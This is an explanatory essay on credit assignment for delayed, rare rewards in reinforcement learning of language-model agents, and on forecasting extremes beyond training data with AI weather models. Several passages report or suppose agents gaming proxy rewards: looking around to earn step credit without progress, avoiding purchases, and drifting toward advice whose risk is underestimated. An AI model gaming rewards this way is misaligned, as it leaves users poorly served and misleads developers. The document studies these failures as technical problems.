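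The gap between simulation and a linear probe seems to widen over long horizons. Pang and colleagues tested both on a next-code model, using 50 simulated futures and counting how often the outcome occurred. For readmission within 30 days, simulation scored 0.668 and the probe scored 0.679. For heart failure at any time after a diabetes diagnosis, simulation scored 0.787 and the probe scored 0.831. About 10% of those patients developed heart failure, so the wider gap was probably due more to the length of the futures than to the rarity of the event.

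Language models' answers can also leave out information that is in their internal state. In *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better* (2026), a model estimated whether cancer patients would die, with an average AUROC of 0.846. Adding five similar patients and their outcomes to the prompt lowered this to about 0.80, but a probe on the model's internal state still reached 0.845. Some of the probe's score may come from the five patients' outcomes, which are also in that state.

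These comparisons favour probes in one respect, because probes are the only readouts that learn from labelled outcomes. A probe can therefore correct the model's probability when it is wrong, provided that the features contain the relevant information and there are enough events to fit the probe. SCOPE and REACH can't do this because they are unbiased estimates of the model's probability, which may be far from the true one.

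Pretraining does little to prevent such errors for rare events. *EHRAdapt* (2026), which adapts language models to medical records, found that large changes in performance on rare events barely affected the total loss, because frequent events dominate it. If an outcome has a true probability of 0.001 and the model assigns it 0.0001, the expected loss at that step rises by only 0.0014, or 0.05% of the model's loss of about 2.8 per event.

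With that error at each of the three steps in the earlier example, REACH would estimate a risk of 0.04% instead of 0.4%, even with no sampling noise. If the model underestimated everyone's risk by the same factor, the ranking of people by risk would not change, and a few labelled cases could correct the scale. But if the harm takes longer to appear than the adviser's records cover, the model will probably give it a probability near zero for everyone, and an AI system trained on those simulated consequences would learn that the advice is safe.

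## How does a reinforcement learner link a late reward to an early action?

An AI adviser influences what happens to its users as well as predicting it, so its developer might want to train it on the results. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives rewards and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to a high reward. If the only reward arrives five years after a conversation of 30 messages, the training method has to work out which messages deserve credit or blame. Researchers call this problem credit assignment.

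### Waiting for the result or learning from the next estimate

Reinforcement learning divides experience into episodes, such as one game or one conversation. At step t the system takes an action aₜ in a situation, or state, sₜ, and then receives a reward Rₜ₊₁. The return from step t adds up all the later rewards:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and any value below 1 makes later rewards count for less. Even a discount that looks mild can make a delayed harm negligible. With γ = 0.99 per day, a harm five years from now counts for about a hundred-millionth of the same harm today, while with γ = 0.999 it counts for 16%. A developer who wants the learner to account for harms five years away needs a γ very close to 1, but the learner then has to link actions to rewards across the whole delay.

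To choose between actions, the learner estimates q(s, a), the average return after taking action a in state s. Monte Carlo learning waits until episodes end and averages their returns. Temporal-difference (TD) learning updates its estimate after every step, using the next estimate in place of the rewards that haven't arrived yet:

q(sₜ, aₜ) ← q(sₜ, aₜ) + α[Rₜ₊₁ + γq(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁) − q(sₜ, aₜ)]

The learning rate α sets how far each update moves the estimate. The expression in square brackets, the TD error, is positive when things are going better than the old estimate implied.

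*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) analyses how delay affects both methods. Monte Carlo estimates are right on average but noisy. Without discounting, the variance of the return from one step equals the variance of the immediate reward, plus the variance in the value of whatever comes next, plus the average variance of the return from there. Any later randomness therefore adds noise to the estimate for every earlier action.

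For the AI adviser, that noise comes from everything else that happens in the user's life. Suppose one piece of advice lowers a well-being score by one point compared with another, while unrelated events shift the score by an independent random amount each year, with a standard deviation of 10 points. After one year, the developer needs about 800 users per piece of advice for the one-point difference to be twice its standard error. After five years, the variance from unrelated events is five times as large, so the developer needs about 4,000.

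TD learning avoids most of this noise, but its estimates start as guesses, and it updates each one using only the next. Take a task whose only reward is 1 at the end, with all estimates starting at zero and α = 0.1. The first episode changes only the estimate for the last action, to 0.1. The estimate for the action before it first changes in the second episode, to 0.01. The estimate for an action ten steps before the last first changes in the eleventh episode, to 0.1¹¹, or one hundred-billionth.

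Arjona-Medina and colleagues conclude that the number of updates needed to remove this bias grows exponentially with the delay. That seems too pessimistic for the simplest case, in which every episode passes through the same states and earns the same reward. Later updates are then much larger than the first, and the estimate ten steps back reaches half its correct value after just over 100 episodes. The estimate a hundred steps back takes about 1,000. The bias lasts much longer when episodes pass through different states, as conversations with a chatbot almost always do, because a state's estimate changes only when the system returns to that state.

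Most practical methods lie between the two. They calculate an action's advantage, which is how much better things went than the estimate for that state. To do this, they add up the TD errors from that step onwards, weighting each by λ raised to the number of steps since the action (times the usual discount). With λ = 0, only the immediate TD error counts, while with λ = 1, the errors add up to the full return minus the starting estimate, as in Monte Carlo learning. At λ = 0.95, a TD error 100 steps later has a weight of only 0.6% before discounting.

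### Paying each step for changing the forecast

RUDDER takes a different approach, which is to move the reward to the step that earned it. Let g₀ be the predicted return before the system does anything, gₜ the prediction after step t, and R the return that finally arrives after step T. The method pays each step the change in the prediction, gₜ − gₜ₋₁, and pays the remaining error, R − g_T, at the end. Together with the starting amount, the payments are

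g₀ + (g₁ − g₀) + (g₂ − g₁) + … + (g_T − g_{T−1}) + (R − g_T) = R

Everything except R cancels. Because the total for every episode stays the same, the best behaviour does too.

If each step's reward is the change in the predicted total reward, and the predictions are correct, the expected sum of future rewards is zero. A correct prediction already equals the average of the correct predictions that could follow it, so on average it doesn't rise or fall. The learner can then judge an action by averaging the reward that comes with it, without waiting for the episode to end or passing estimates back one step at a time.

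In this invented episode, a chatbot advises a user who wants to borrow money. The return is 1 if the user repays the loan and 0 if not.

| Step | Predicted chance of repayment | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation begins | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Chatbot asks about income | 0.82 | +0.02 |
| Chatbot recommends a larger loan | 0.60 | −0.22 |
| Chatbot helps to plan a budget | 0.70 | +0.10 |
| Chatbot suggests automatic payments | 0.72 | +0.02 |
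| User repays | 1.00 | +0.28 |

The rewards for the steps add up to 1. If the user had defaulted, the last reward would have been −0.72 and the total 0, but the recommendation of a larger loan would still have received −0.22. A method that used only the outcome would have rewarded that recommendation when the user repaid. Here the effect of luck is included in the last row, where it doesn't affect the estimates for the earlier steps.

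Arjona-Medina and colleagues get the predictions by training an LSTM, a network that carries a memory through a sequence, to estimate the return at every step of finished episodes. This turns much of the reinforcement learning problem into supervised prediction, which requires cases whose outcome is known.

If the network's forecast were 0.1 too high at every step, the error would be harmless because the differences between steps would be unchanged. But if the network hadn't learned that larger loans are dangerous, its forecast would stay at 0.82 after the recommendation, and the penalty would be assigned to the first sign of trouble, such as a missed payment. The best behaviour would still be the same in theory, but finding it would again be slow.

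A network that reads the whole episode can also rely on late signs of the outcome instead of the early action that caused it. For example, an overdue notice predicts default better than the advice that led to the default. Feeding the network the changes between consecutive steps reduces this problem, because later inputs then don't repeat what happened earlier.

In one test, an agent could defuse a bomb for a reward of 1,000 at the end of the episode, which it received half the time. Each step towards the bomb brought a small penalty, and each step away brought a small reward. RUDDER learned the task in far fewer episodes than Monte Carlo or TD learning, and its lead grew as the delay got longer. The results were weaker on 52 Atari games, where adding RUDDER to a standard method raised the final score on 29 games and lowered it on 23. There were clear gains on four games that the researchers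 had picked for their delayed rewards. The network processed the games in 500-frame pieces, so it could not connect events further apart than that.

### When seven batches in eight contain no failure

The reward in the bomb task is delayed but not rare, because an agent that reaches the bomb gets it half the time. A rare failure may not appear in the training data at all. In *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models*, Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) train a language model on batches of 128 episodes, with eight attempts at each of 16 tasks. If a failure has a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring per episode, a batch has a 0.999¹²⁸, or 88%, chance of containing none. Over a full run of 150 batches, about 19 such failures would occur, in about 18 of the batches.

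The system would learn less than one might expect even from those 18 batches. The baseline method in this work is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which has no critic. For each group of eight attempts at one task, it gives every step of an attempt the same advantage, which is the attempt's reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one attempt fails and the others do equally well, every step of the failed attempt gets −2.65 and every step of the others gets +0.38.

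Suppose all eight attempts gave the same risky advice. The seven lucky attempts push that advice up by 7 × 0.38, exactly as much as the unlucky one pushes it down, so the system learns nothing about it. It can learn only from groups where some attempts avoided the advice. If half of all attempts avoid it and the safe alternative never fails, about 10 of the 2,400 groups in a run will contain a useful comparison.

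A larger penalty for failure doesn't help here. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale, so a failure with a penalty of 1,000 gets the same −2.65 as a failure with a penalty of 1. No attempt in a group of eight can be more than about 2.65 standard deviations from the mean. A method without this division would keep the penalty's size, but it would have to estimate an average penalty of 1 per episode from episodes with a standard deviation of about 32.

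TD learning gives unstable risk estimates when failures are rare. If failures occur once every 1,000 episodes on average and α = 0.1, one failure raises the estimated risk of the last action by 0.1, a hundred times the true risk. After 44 episodes without another failure, the increase has faded to about 0.001, and it keeps fading until the next failure. The estimate is therefore nearly always either far too high or close to zero. A much smaller α would smooth it out, but estimates would then take longer to spread back to the early actions of a long episode.

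### A trained critic loses track far from the outcome

PPO (proximal policy optimisation), another standard method, trains a critic alongside the system to predict the return from each point in an episode. The critic could in principle provide the forecasts that RUDDER needs. However, its forecasts are useful only if they show which of two actions is better, which is harder than predicting roughly how an episode will go.

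In *From Outcomes to Steps*, Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026) tested how well a critic ranks actions in ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. They stopped an agent partway through a task, sampled several possible next actions and let the agent continue from each one several times. They used the average result of each action's continuations as its reference value, then counted how often the critic ranked a pair of actions in the same order as their reference values. They did this separately for points grouped into thirds by the number of steps remaining in the episode.

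The critic's ranking got worse with distance and approached chance in the furthest third. The ranking improved during training, but not steadily. The critic's training error fell, then rose and fluctuated.

Noise in the reference values may explain part of this decline. If two early actions lead to success 60% and 65% of the time, and the researchers run eight continuations of each, the reference will put them in the right order only about 58% of the time. Even a perfect critic would then appear close to chance. But the critic's predictions of the overall return also got worse with distance, so noise in the ranking probably isn't the whole explanation.

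The remedy, called SCALE, gives the critic a second output, the probability that the task will eventually succeed. The researchers train this output directly on whether each episode succeeded. Each action gets credit for the change in that probability, plus a share of the changes over the following steps. SCALE then adds this credit to PPO's usual advantage. For a task that ends in success or failure, the change in probability at each step equals the reward RUDDER assigns to that step.

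SCALE also reduces the credit when the success predictions are poor. It starts from their Brier score, or average squared error, and compares it with the score from predicting the batch's success rate S̄ for every case:

q = 1 − Brier score / [S̄(1 − S̄)]

If 60% of attempts succeed, the comparison score is 0.24, and a predictor with a Brier score of 0.12 gets q = 0.5. SCALE sets q to zero if it is negative, then multiplies it by a measure of how much of the variation in success the predictions explain.

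With a 7-billion-parameter language model, SCALE succeeded on 97.4% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 80.4% for PPO, and on 83.8% of WebShop tasks, compared with 68.7%. The success credit may account for only part of the improvement. On a function-calling benchmark, SCALE averaged 51.75% and PPO 36.25%, but a version of SCALE without the success credit still reached 46.25%. Learning to predict success may have improved the critic's other predictions.

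SCALE would help little with a failure that occurs in 1 in 1,000 episodes. In a batch without failures, S̄ is 1 and the comparison score is zero, so a predictor that assigns even a small risk gets a weight of zero. About 88% of 128-episode batches would contain no failures, so the extra credit would be switched off for them. That is reasonable when a batch contains no evidence, but it leaves the system with only the ordinary critic.

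Liu and colleagues also prove that the success credit ranks two actions correctly on average if their true chances of success differ by more than twice the critic's error. When the difference is smaller, collecting more episodes may not correct the ranking. The guarantee would cover a comparison between advice that harms 1 user in 1,000 and advice that harms nobody only if the critic's error were below 0.0005.

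### Asking a pretrained model whether each step helped

Fan and colleagues get their step scores from Jev 1.13, a commercial model that answers yes-or-no questions with probabilities and that they never train on the task. For every step, they ask it whether the step made progress towards completing the task, given everything earlier in the log. They take each score, subtract the average for all steps in the eight attempts, divide by the standard deviation, and add the result to GRPO's advantage. They call this method DM-PRM, for decision-model process reward model.

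DM-PRM raised a 1.5-billion-parameter agent's success rate on ALFWorld from 66.3% to 90.0%, and from 63.7% to 92.9% in rooms the agent had not seen in training. On WebShop, the success rate rose from 59.1% to 72.2%, after the researchers changed how they compared the scores.

Much of the benefit came early, when the agent rarely succeeded. In the first batch, all eight attempts failed on 9 of the 16 ALFWorld tasks and 14 of the 16 WebShop tasks. When every attempt at a task has the same outcome, GRPO learns nothing about the task from them, but the judge still gave sensible steps higher scores. On the nine failed ALFWorld tasks, going somewhere new, opening something or handling an object made up 21% of all steps but 93% of those in the top tenth by credit.

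Replacing the judge with a crude rule produced worse results than using GRPO alone. The rule gave a score of 0 to invalid, repeated or ineffective actions and 1 to all others. The agent learned to look around and check what it was carrying, which earned a score of 1 without advancing the task. After 60 batches, it solved 11% of tasks in familiar rooms, compared with 37% for GRPO alone and 72% with the judge, though each figure comes from a single run.

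The judge could see from the last line of the log whether the attempt had succeeded, an advantage that a judge of five-year outcomes would lack. The scores didn't simply copy the outcome, which explained only 7% of their variation, while the kind of step explained 39%. But knowing that a purchase was wrong makes it much easier to identify the earlier mistaken click, and the WebShop question included an explicit instruction to use the outcome in this way.

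Nobody outside the company that makes Jev 1.13 knows what data it was trained on. Both benchmarks are public and popular, so the data may have included solutions to them. The researchers also supplied some knowledge of their own through the final WebShop question, which explains at length which kinds of browsing count as progress. They chose it from four versions by testing them on labelled examples.

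WebShop also showed how good scores can teach bad behaviour. An untrained agent often buys the wrong product, so the judge gave purchases an average score of 0.08, compared with 0.46 for searching, 0.47 for going back to the search page and 0.20 for all steps. The ordinary comparison with the overall average would therefore have rewarded the agent for browsing and penalised it for buying. In a pilot run, the number of episodes with a purchase fell from 39 to 23 out of 128 within three batches. The researchers fixed this by comparing each step only with others of the same kind, such as purchases with other purchases.

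An AI adviser could go wrong in a similar way. If its first referrals to debt counsellors are clumsy, a judge may give most of them low scores, and the adviser may learn to stop making referrals instead of making better ones. The researchers could spot the WebShop problem from the average scores in the first batch because they knew that the agent had to buy something. The kinds of advice a good adviser must give are less obvious.

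The WebShop gain may also be smaller on new tasks. In the standard version of the benchmark, 91% of validation goals also appear in training. On goals the agent had never trained on, success rose from 69.2% to 77.0%, with one run per method.

A pretrained model can also measure progress without rating each step. *TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trains agents to answer questions that need long searches. After each search or page visit, a frozen copy of the original language model calculates how probable the correct answer is, given what the agent has found so far. The agent gets credit for closing the gap between the average log-probability of the answer's tokens and zero, which means certainty. Halving the gap always earns the same basic credit, log 2, and useless searches add nothing to the total.

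On a benchmark of hard search questions, this method raised one model's score from 7.2 to 35.6 and a larger model's from 8.4 to 42.6. Those gains are relative to untrained agents, so they include any contribution from the ordinary outcome reward. The method also requires the correct answer during training, which is unavailable for outcomes such as how a user's next five years will go.

### Reasoning backwards from the outcome

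Hindsight credit assignment starts from the outcome and asks how much more common an action is among the episodes that ended that way. By Bayes' rule,

P(action | state, outcome) / P(action | state) = P(outcome | state, action) / P(outcome | state)

If a chatbot recommends a large loan in 20% of its conversations about debt, but in 50% of those that end in default, the recommendation is 2.5 times as common in conversations that end in default as in debt conversations overall. Default is therefore also 2.5 times as likely after that recommendation as it is on average.

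This approach suits rare outcomes because the ratio is the same whether 10% or 0.1% of users default, so the method never has to estimate a tiny probability. Epidemiologists use similar reasoning in case-control studies, which start with people who have a disease and look back at what they were exposed to. The method still needs enough defaults to estimate the ratio precisely. With only 20 defaults, ten of them after the recommendation, the ratio could plausibly be anything from about 1.4 to 3.6.

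In *RELACE*, Chakrabarti and Indurthi (2026) replace this count with a language model. After an episode ends, they calculate how likely the agent was to take each action, first given the original prompt and then given a prompt that includes the final result. They adjust the ratio of these two probabilities, multiply the step's reward by it, and compare the weighted reward with those from other attempts that passed through the same state. They describe the weights as a measure of relevance and do not claim that the weights show what caused the outcome.

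If failure earns a reward of zero, every step in a failed episode receives zero credit whatever its weight, so the weights can't be used to find the mistake. The steps can only look worse in comparison with those of successful attempts from the same state. To use this method for rare harms, a developer would have to give the harm its own reward, such as −1.

RELACE lets us compare several sources of credit on the same 1.5-billion-parameter agent. GraphGPO, in the third row, assigns credit using a map of the states that different attempts visited.

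| Method | Source of step credit | ALFWorld | WebShop | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | None | 66.3% | 59.1% | Fan and colleagues |
| DM-PRM with GRPO | Pretrained judge | 90.0% | 72.2% | Fan and colleagues |
| DM-PRM with GraphGPO | Pretrained judge and map of states | 94.0% | 75.9% | Fan and colleagues |
| SCALE | Critic trained on outcomes | 93.4% | 78.1% | Liu and colleagues |
| RELACE | Agent's own probabilities in hindsight | 96.4% | 79.4% | Chakrabarti and Indurthi |

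The papers evaluate their methods differently, so gaps of a few points mean little. But nothing in the table suggests that a pretrained judge beats a well-trained critic when successes are plentiful. Fan and colleagues compare their method with a published PPO result of 54.4% on ALFWorld, which makes critics look much weaker than they do in SCALE.

### Conditions for trusting a trained critic

*Trust the Critic More* (Wen, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to write proofs for olympiad mathematics problems, often using a critic's estimate in place of the actual outcome. The method, actor-critic with action chunking, cuts an earlier attempt at a random point and generates 16 continuations of up to 10,000 tokens each. The critic estimates the chance of success at the end of each continuation, and the advantage is that estimate minus the group's average. This corresponds to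 λ = 0, since the final reward plays no part. The critic is the same language model given a separate prompt, so it draws on both pretraining and training on the task.

The researchers use the critic on a problem only if the critic's average error across recent problems is below a threshold, its last recorded error on that problem is below a stricter threshold, and the model has solved the problem at least once. They then put a successful solution in the critic's prompt, which lowers its error. They still run a quarter of these problems to the end to check that the critic remains accurate.

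Under these conditions the method passed GRPO's best score, 18.5%, with about 40% of the computation for generating text, and later reached 20.6%. With shorter continuations of 2,000 tokens, the score peaked at 16.6%, probably because the critic had less new work to evaluate. In a simplified version of the method, the problem-by-problem check raised the score after 40 training steps from 13.1% to 15.3%.

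This doesn't contradict the results from SCALE, because the critic here, unlike an ordinary PPO critic, is given a correct solution, evaluates long stretches of work, and is repeatedly checked against real outcomes. The researchers acknowledge that these checks require complete attempts and repeated passes through the same problems.

For rare harms, the same checks could create false confidence, since a critic that always predicted "no harm" would easily pass a test based on average error. The critic used here also outputs values in steps of 0.1, which is too coarse to distinguish a risk of 1 in 1,000 from no risk. A developer would need to check its accuracy specifically on harmed users, which again requires having enough of them in the data.

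### What carries over to outcomes years away

The tasks in these experiments are short, with at most 50 steps in ALFWorld and 15 in WebShop. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers, gives a typical length of 10 to more than 100 turns for language-model agents. Success is also common by the end of training, and results arrive quickly. Fan and colleagues completed 150 rounds of training on ALFWorld in 25 to 60 hours, depending on the hardware. If each round had to wait five years for its outcomes, the same training would take 750 years.

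Software tasks can also be restarted from a saved point, which is how Liu and colleagues tested their critic. Zhang proves that comparing two actions from the same restored state gives an unbiased estimate of the difference the choice makes, as long as everything afterwards follows the same rules. This method doesn't work for advice to users, because nobody can return a user to the day of the conversation and give different advice.

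Logs alone may not be enough to tell even whether an action helped or hurt. Zhang gives an abstract example that can be restated in terms of a financial adviser. Suppose half of the adviser's clients have hidden savings, the adviser recommends a loan only to them, and every client ends up fine. The loans may have rescued all the clients who got them. Or they may have made no difference to those clients but would have ruined everyone else. Loans help on average in the first case and hurt on average in the second, but the records would be identical.

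A chatbot avoids this problem if it chooses its replies using only the text of the conversation and some randomness. A user's hidden savings can then affect its choice only through what the user wrote. The developer could therefore use the chatbot's logs to find out which advice works better, provided that the chatbot sometimes gives each kind in similar conversations. The developer would still need thousands of users and have to wait years.

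RUDDER's arithmetic works over any length of time, and may be the most useful thing to carry over. If a survival model or a pretrained record model predicts that a piece of advice raises a user's five-year risk from 0.1% to 0.3%, the developer can apply 0.002 times the full penalty for the harm on the day the advice is given, then correct it when the outcome is known. But the feedback is only as good as the forecast, and the system will tend to drift towards advice whose risk the forecast underestimates, much as the ALFWorld agent drifted towards looking around.

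A critic trained only on outcomes seems a poor source for such forecasts, since it was least reliable furthest from the outcome. A pretrained judge can at least recognise a danger that people have written about, such as borrowing at very high interest, but not one that nobody has noticed. For example, a model trained on everything doctors had written by 1960 would have had no basis for scoring a DES prescription lower because it could cause cancer in the patient's daughter.

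Zhang treats scores from critics and judges as proxies for an action's real effect until someone checks them against what happens afterward. The same applies to scores from reward models trained on human ratings.

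## Can a model predict events more extreme than any it has seen?

A forecast of long-term harm may have to cover harms worse than any recorded so far. Suppose 50 of the AI adviser's 100,000 users have each lost more than $10,000 by following its advice, and the largest loss is $50,000. The developer wants to know how many people would lose more than $110,000 if the service grew to 10 million users. Unlike the rare classes in the image experiments, which had at least a few training examples, losses this large have none, so any answer has to extend a pattern beyond the data.

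### Why training on average error neglects the tail

Extreme cases, like rare events in medical records, barely affect the average error that most models learn to reduce. Suppose a weather model's temperature forecasts are usually off by 1°C, but are off by 5°C in the hottest 1 in 1,000 cases. The hot cases contribute only 0.025 to an average squared error of 1.024. Getting all of them exactly right would lower the average by about as much as reducing the ordinary errors by 1.3%.

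Squared error causes another problem, which would remain even with unlimited data. The forecast that minimises it is the mean of the possible outcomes. If tomorrow has a 90% chance of reaching 30°C and a 10% chance of reaching 40°C, the forecast that minimises squared error is 31°C, even for a model that has learned exactly how likely 40°C is. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) argues that this damping of extremes depends on the loss and the training data, not the network's architecture.

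A model that predicts the whole range of outcomes avoids the second problem but still has few extreme cases to learn from. Methods such as REACH reduce the sampling error in simulated patient futures but don't add extreme cases to the training data.

### The generalised Pareto formula

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the tail. One of its main results is that, for a very wide range of distributions, the amounts by which cases exceed a high threshold approximately follow a single formula. Among the cases above the threshold, the share that exceed it by more than y is

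(1 + shape × y / scale)^(−1 / shape)

The scale sets the typical size of the excess, and the shape sets how quickly large excesses become rare. As the shape approaches 0, the formula becomes exp(−y / scale), so each step of the same size divides the probability by the same factor. With a positive shape, each step divides the probability by a smaller factor than the step before, which makes the tail heavy. A negative shape puts an upper limit on the excess.

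For the adviser's users, we set the threshold at $10,000 and measure losses in units of $10,000, with a scale of 1. A loss of $110,000 is $100,000 above the threshold, so y = 10. The table shows how many of the 50 users should have losses above each amount.

| Loss above | y | Expected users, shape near 0 | Expected users, shape 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 1 | 18 | 20 |
| $40,000 | 3 | 2.5 | 4.8 |
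| $60,000 | 5 | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| $110,000 | 10 | 0.002 | 0.2 |

The two shapes are hard to tell apart in the range where the developer has data, but at y = 10 the probability is about 0.000045 with a shape near 0 and 0.0041 with a shape of 0.2, a 90-fold difference. With 10 million users, 5,000 of them would lose more than $10,000. If the shape is 0.2, about 20 of those users would lose more than $110,000, whereas if it is near 0, there is about a one-in-five chance that anyone would.

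The standard error of the estimated shape is roughly (1 + shape)/√n, where n is the number of cases above the threshold. With 50 cases and a true shape of 0.2, the standard error is 0.17, so a shape of 0 is also consistent with the data. With 150 cases it would be about 0.1, and a 95% interval would run from about 0 to 0.4. The probability at y = 10 would still vary 400-fold across that interval.

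Lowering the threshold would bring in more cases, but the formula is accurate only far enough out in the tail. *Radial Tail Repair* (Cherkaoui, Halconruy and Ocello, 2026) derives an error bound that includes both effects and grows with the logarithm of the distance extrapolated. The theory also needs a graded measure, such as money lost, because a yes-or-no record of harm has no larger values to extrapolate to.

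### Removing the strongest storms from training

Weather forecasting is a good test of extrapolation, but not of learning from long-delayed outcomes, because the outcome is known within days. Most AI weather models train on ERA5, a reconstruction of the world's weather over several decades, and learn to predict how the whole atmosphere will change over the next few hours. Like other pretrained models, they learn from broad data rather than from examples of one kind of disaster.

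Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, trained the weather model FourCastNet on data without the strongest storms. Stronger tropical cyclones have lower air pressure at their centres, so the researchers deleted every moment between 1979 and 2015 when the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa). This removed a quarter of the data, including almost all storms of Category 3 and above. A control version was trained with the same amount of data removed at random, but with the strong storms kept. The researchers tested the models on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, with pressures below 970 hPa.

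The control version did about as well as a model trained on all the data. The version trained without strong storms predicted pressures that barely fell below 980 hPa, so it predicted a Category 3 storm where a Category 5 one occurred. When its forecast started from a storm already stronger than any tropical storm in its training data, it predicted the storm would weaken. Ordinary tests would have missed this failure, because the model was about as accurate as the others on global weather, weaker storms and the paths of the strong ones.

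The edited data still contained pressures below 988 hPa in mid-latitude storms. These examples didn't help, probably because such storms work differently. Contrasts between warm and cold air drive them, whereas tropical cyclones run on heat released by condensing water, and low pressure comes with different winds in the two kinds of storm.

Strong tropical cyclones from another ocean did help. Two further versions of the model were trained without strong storms from just one ocean, the western Pacific for one version and the North Atlantic for the other. Both predicted that every test storm in that ocean would strengthen, and many of the forecast pressures were well below 970 hPa. For three of the 13 western Pacific storms, the forecasts were about as good as those of the model trained on all the data.

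Similarly, if one country's records contain no ruinous losses from a certain kind of loan, the AI adviser might learn about them from the records of another country where people took out the same loans. Records of large gambling losses would probably be less useful, even if the sums were identical.

Sun and colleagues tested only one model, and newer ones are better at forecasting cyclones. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) evaluated three newer models on 178 tropical cyclones. The two operational models outperformed the physics-based ensemble by a wider margin near cyclones than globally. But those two models had strong storms in their training data, so the result doesn't show that they could forecast such storms without training on them.

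### Forecasting record-breaking weather

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares three AI models with HRES, a physics-based forecast from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. A value counted as a record if it went beyond anything in ERA5 for that place and calendar month from 1979 to 2017. Two of the AI models, GraphCast and FuXi, beat HRES on temperature overall, but HRES beat all three on record heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time. The further a temperature rose above the old record, the more the AI models under-predicted it. The researchers suggest that AI forecasts have a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data.

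In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) point out that a perfect forecast of the mean would show the same pattern. Suppose temperature has a predictable part with a standard deviation of 3°C and an unpredictable part with a standard deviation of 1°C. The unpredictable part then contributes 1°C on average on days that are 10°C above normal, and 1.5°C on days that are 15°C above normal. The mean forecast leaves this part out, so its error grows linearly without any cap.

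That argument doesn't explain why HRES did better. A single run picked at random from the possible futures would fall short of observed records by just as much on average, because its random part is unrelated to what happened. Some of the difference may come from the data the forecasts were judged against. Zhang and colleagues mostly judged the AI models against ERA5 and HRES against its own starting conditions. When Van Velthoven and colleagues judged them all against ERA5, the AI models had smaller errors on temperature records, but HRES had smaller errors when its starting conditions were used for all of them. HRES was better on the strength of record winds with either dataset.

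A fairer comparison uses ensembles, which are sets of forecasts meant to cover the range of possible outcomes. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) compared two AI ensembles with the European Centre's physics-based one on heat records in 2022. They also tested the physics-based ensemble after correcting its mean and spread using two years of past forecasts.

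| Ensemble | Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble | Observed records per forecast record | Improvement in Brier score, three days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | 39–45% | 1.48 | – |
| Physics-based, corrected | 9–16% | 0.72 | 14% |
| GenCast (AI) | 11–21% | about 0.95 | 21% |
| WeatherNext 2 (AI) | 9–17% | 0.97 | 24% |

The AI ensembles forecast about the right number of records, while the raw physics-based ensemble forecast too few. The simple correction removed most of the misses but made the physics-based ensemble forecast too many records.

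These results depend on which weather dataset is treated as correct. ERA5 contained 622,799 heat records in 2022 and HRES's starting conditions contained 795,818, but only 317,268 were in both. The AI advantage was inconsistent when forecasts were compared with ERA5. The AI ensembles did better again when forecasts were compared with measurements from 5,778 weather stations. There, 50–52% of records were hotter than every forecast in the ensemble, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based ensemble.

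Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles on more extreme events, using thresholds beyond the old record. They scored the forecasts on both the chance and the size of an extreme. For heat two days ahead, the AI ensembles' advantage was 18–34% at the old record. It was 55–62% at two standard deviations beyond the record, with the standard deviation based on how much the monthly maximum varies from year to year.

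Those figures are weaker evidence of skill at forecasting extreme heat than they seem. Only 28 observations were that extreme, and they may have come from just a few heatwaves. The gain came almost entirely from cases where no such heat occurred. The physics-based ensemble had forecast such heat about eight times too often. On the 28 observations, WeatherNext 2's forecasts were 18% worse than the physics-based ones.

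The results for cold are better evidence of skill in the tail. In 203 cases equally far beyond the cold record, WeatherNext 2's tail error averaged 0.38°C, compared with 0.74°C for the physics-based ensemble. But in ten-day forecasts of wind equally far beyond the record, only one of the four AI ensembles beat the physics-based one on the combined score.

A model can predict record heat and still fail on cyclones stronger than any in its training data, because a local record may not be new to a model trained on the whole world. London had never reached 40°C before July 2022, but temperatures that high are common in southern Spain. The edited data that Sun and colleagues used contained no equivalent of a Category 5 storm anywhere in the world.

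Even forecasts of the mean contain useful information about extremes. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) applied the same statistical recalibration to forecasts from GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, FuXi and HRES. After recalibration, GraphCast and FuXi were the most informative in most settings, and the ranking hardly changed at record thresholds. The recalibration used the same data as the evaluation, so a forecaster might gain less in practice. The result resembles the earlier ones with linear probes, where a small fitted correction recovered information missing from the model's output.

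### Adding a tail to a pretrained model

Many generative models can't produce a heavy tail. They turn draws from a normal distribution into samples, and the network can stretch the distance between two draws by only a limited factor. If that factor is 10, a sample 100 units above the centre needs a normal draw of at least 10, which happens about once in 10²³ draws. River flows and financial losses can reach such extremes far more often.

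Cherkaoui and colleagues correct this without retraining the model. They describe each sample by its distance from the centre and its direction. For river flows, the direction would be the relative flow at each gauge. They fit a heavy-tailed curve to the distances above a chosen threshold in the real data, and another to those in the model's samples. They then stretch the model's extreme samples until the two curves match.

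Suppose the share of extreme cases beyond r times the threshold is 1/r² in the real data but 1/r⁴ in the model's samples. Then 1 in 81 of the model's extreme samples is beyond 3 times the threshold, while 1 in 81 real extremes is beyond 9 times, so the method moves a generated 3 to 9. The direction comes from the pretrained model, so only a few numbers need to be estimated from the tail data. If the model is wrong about which rivers flood together, the correction does not fix that error.

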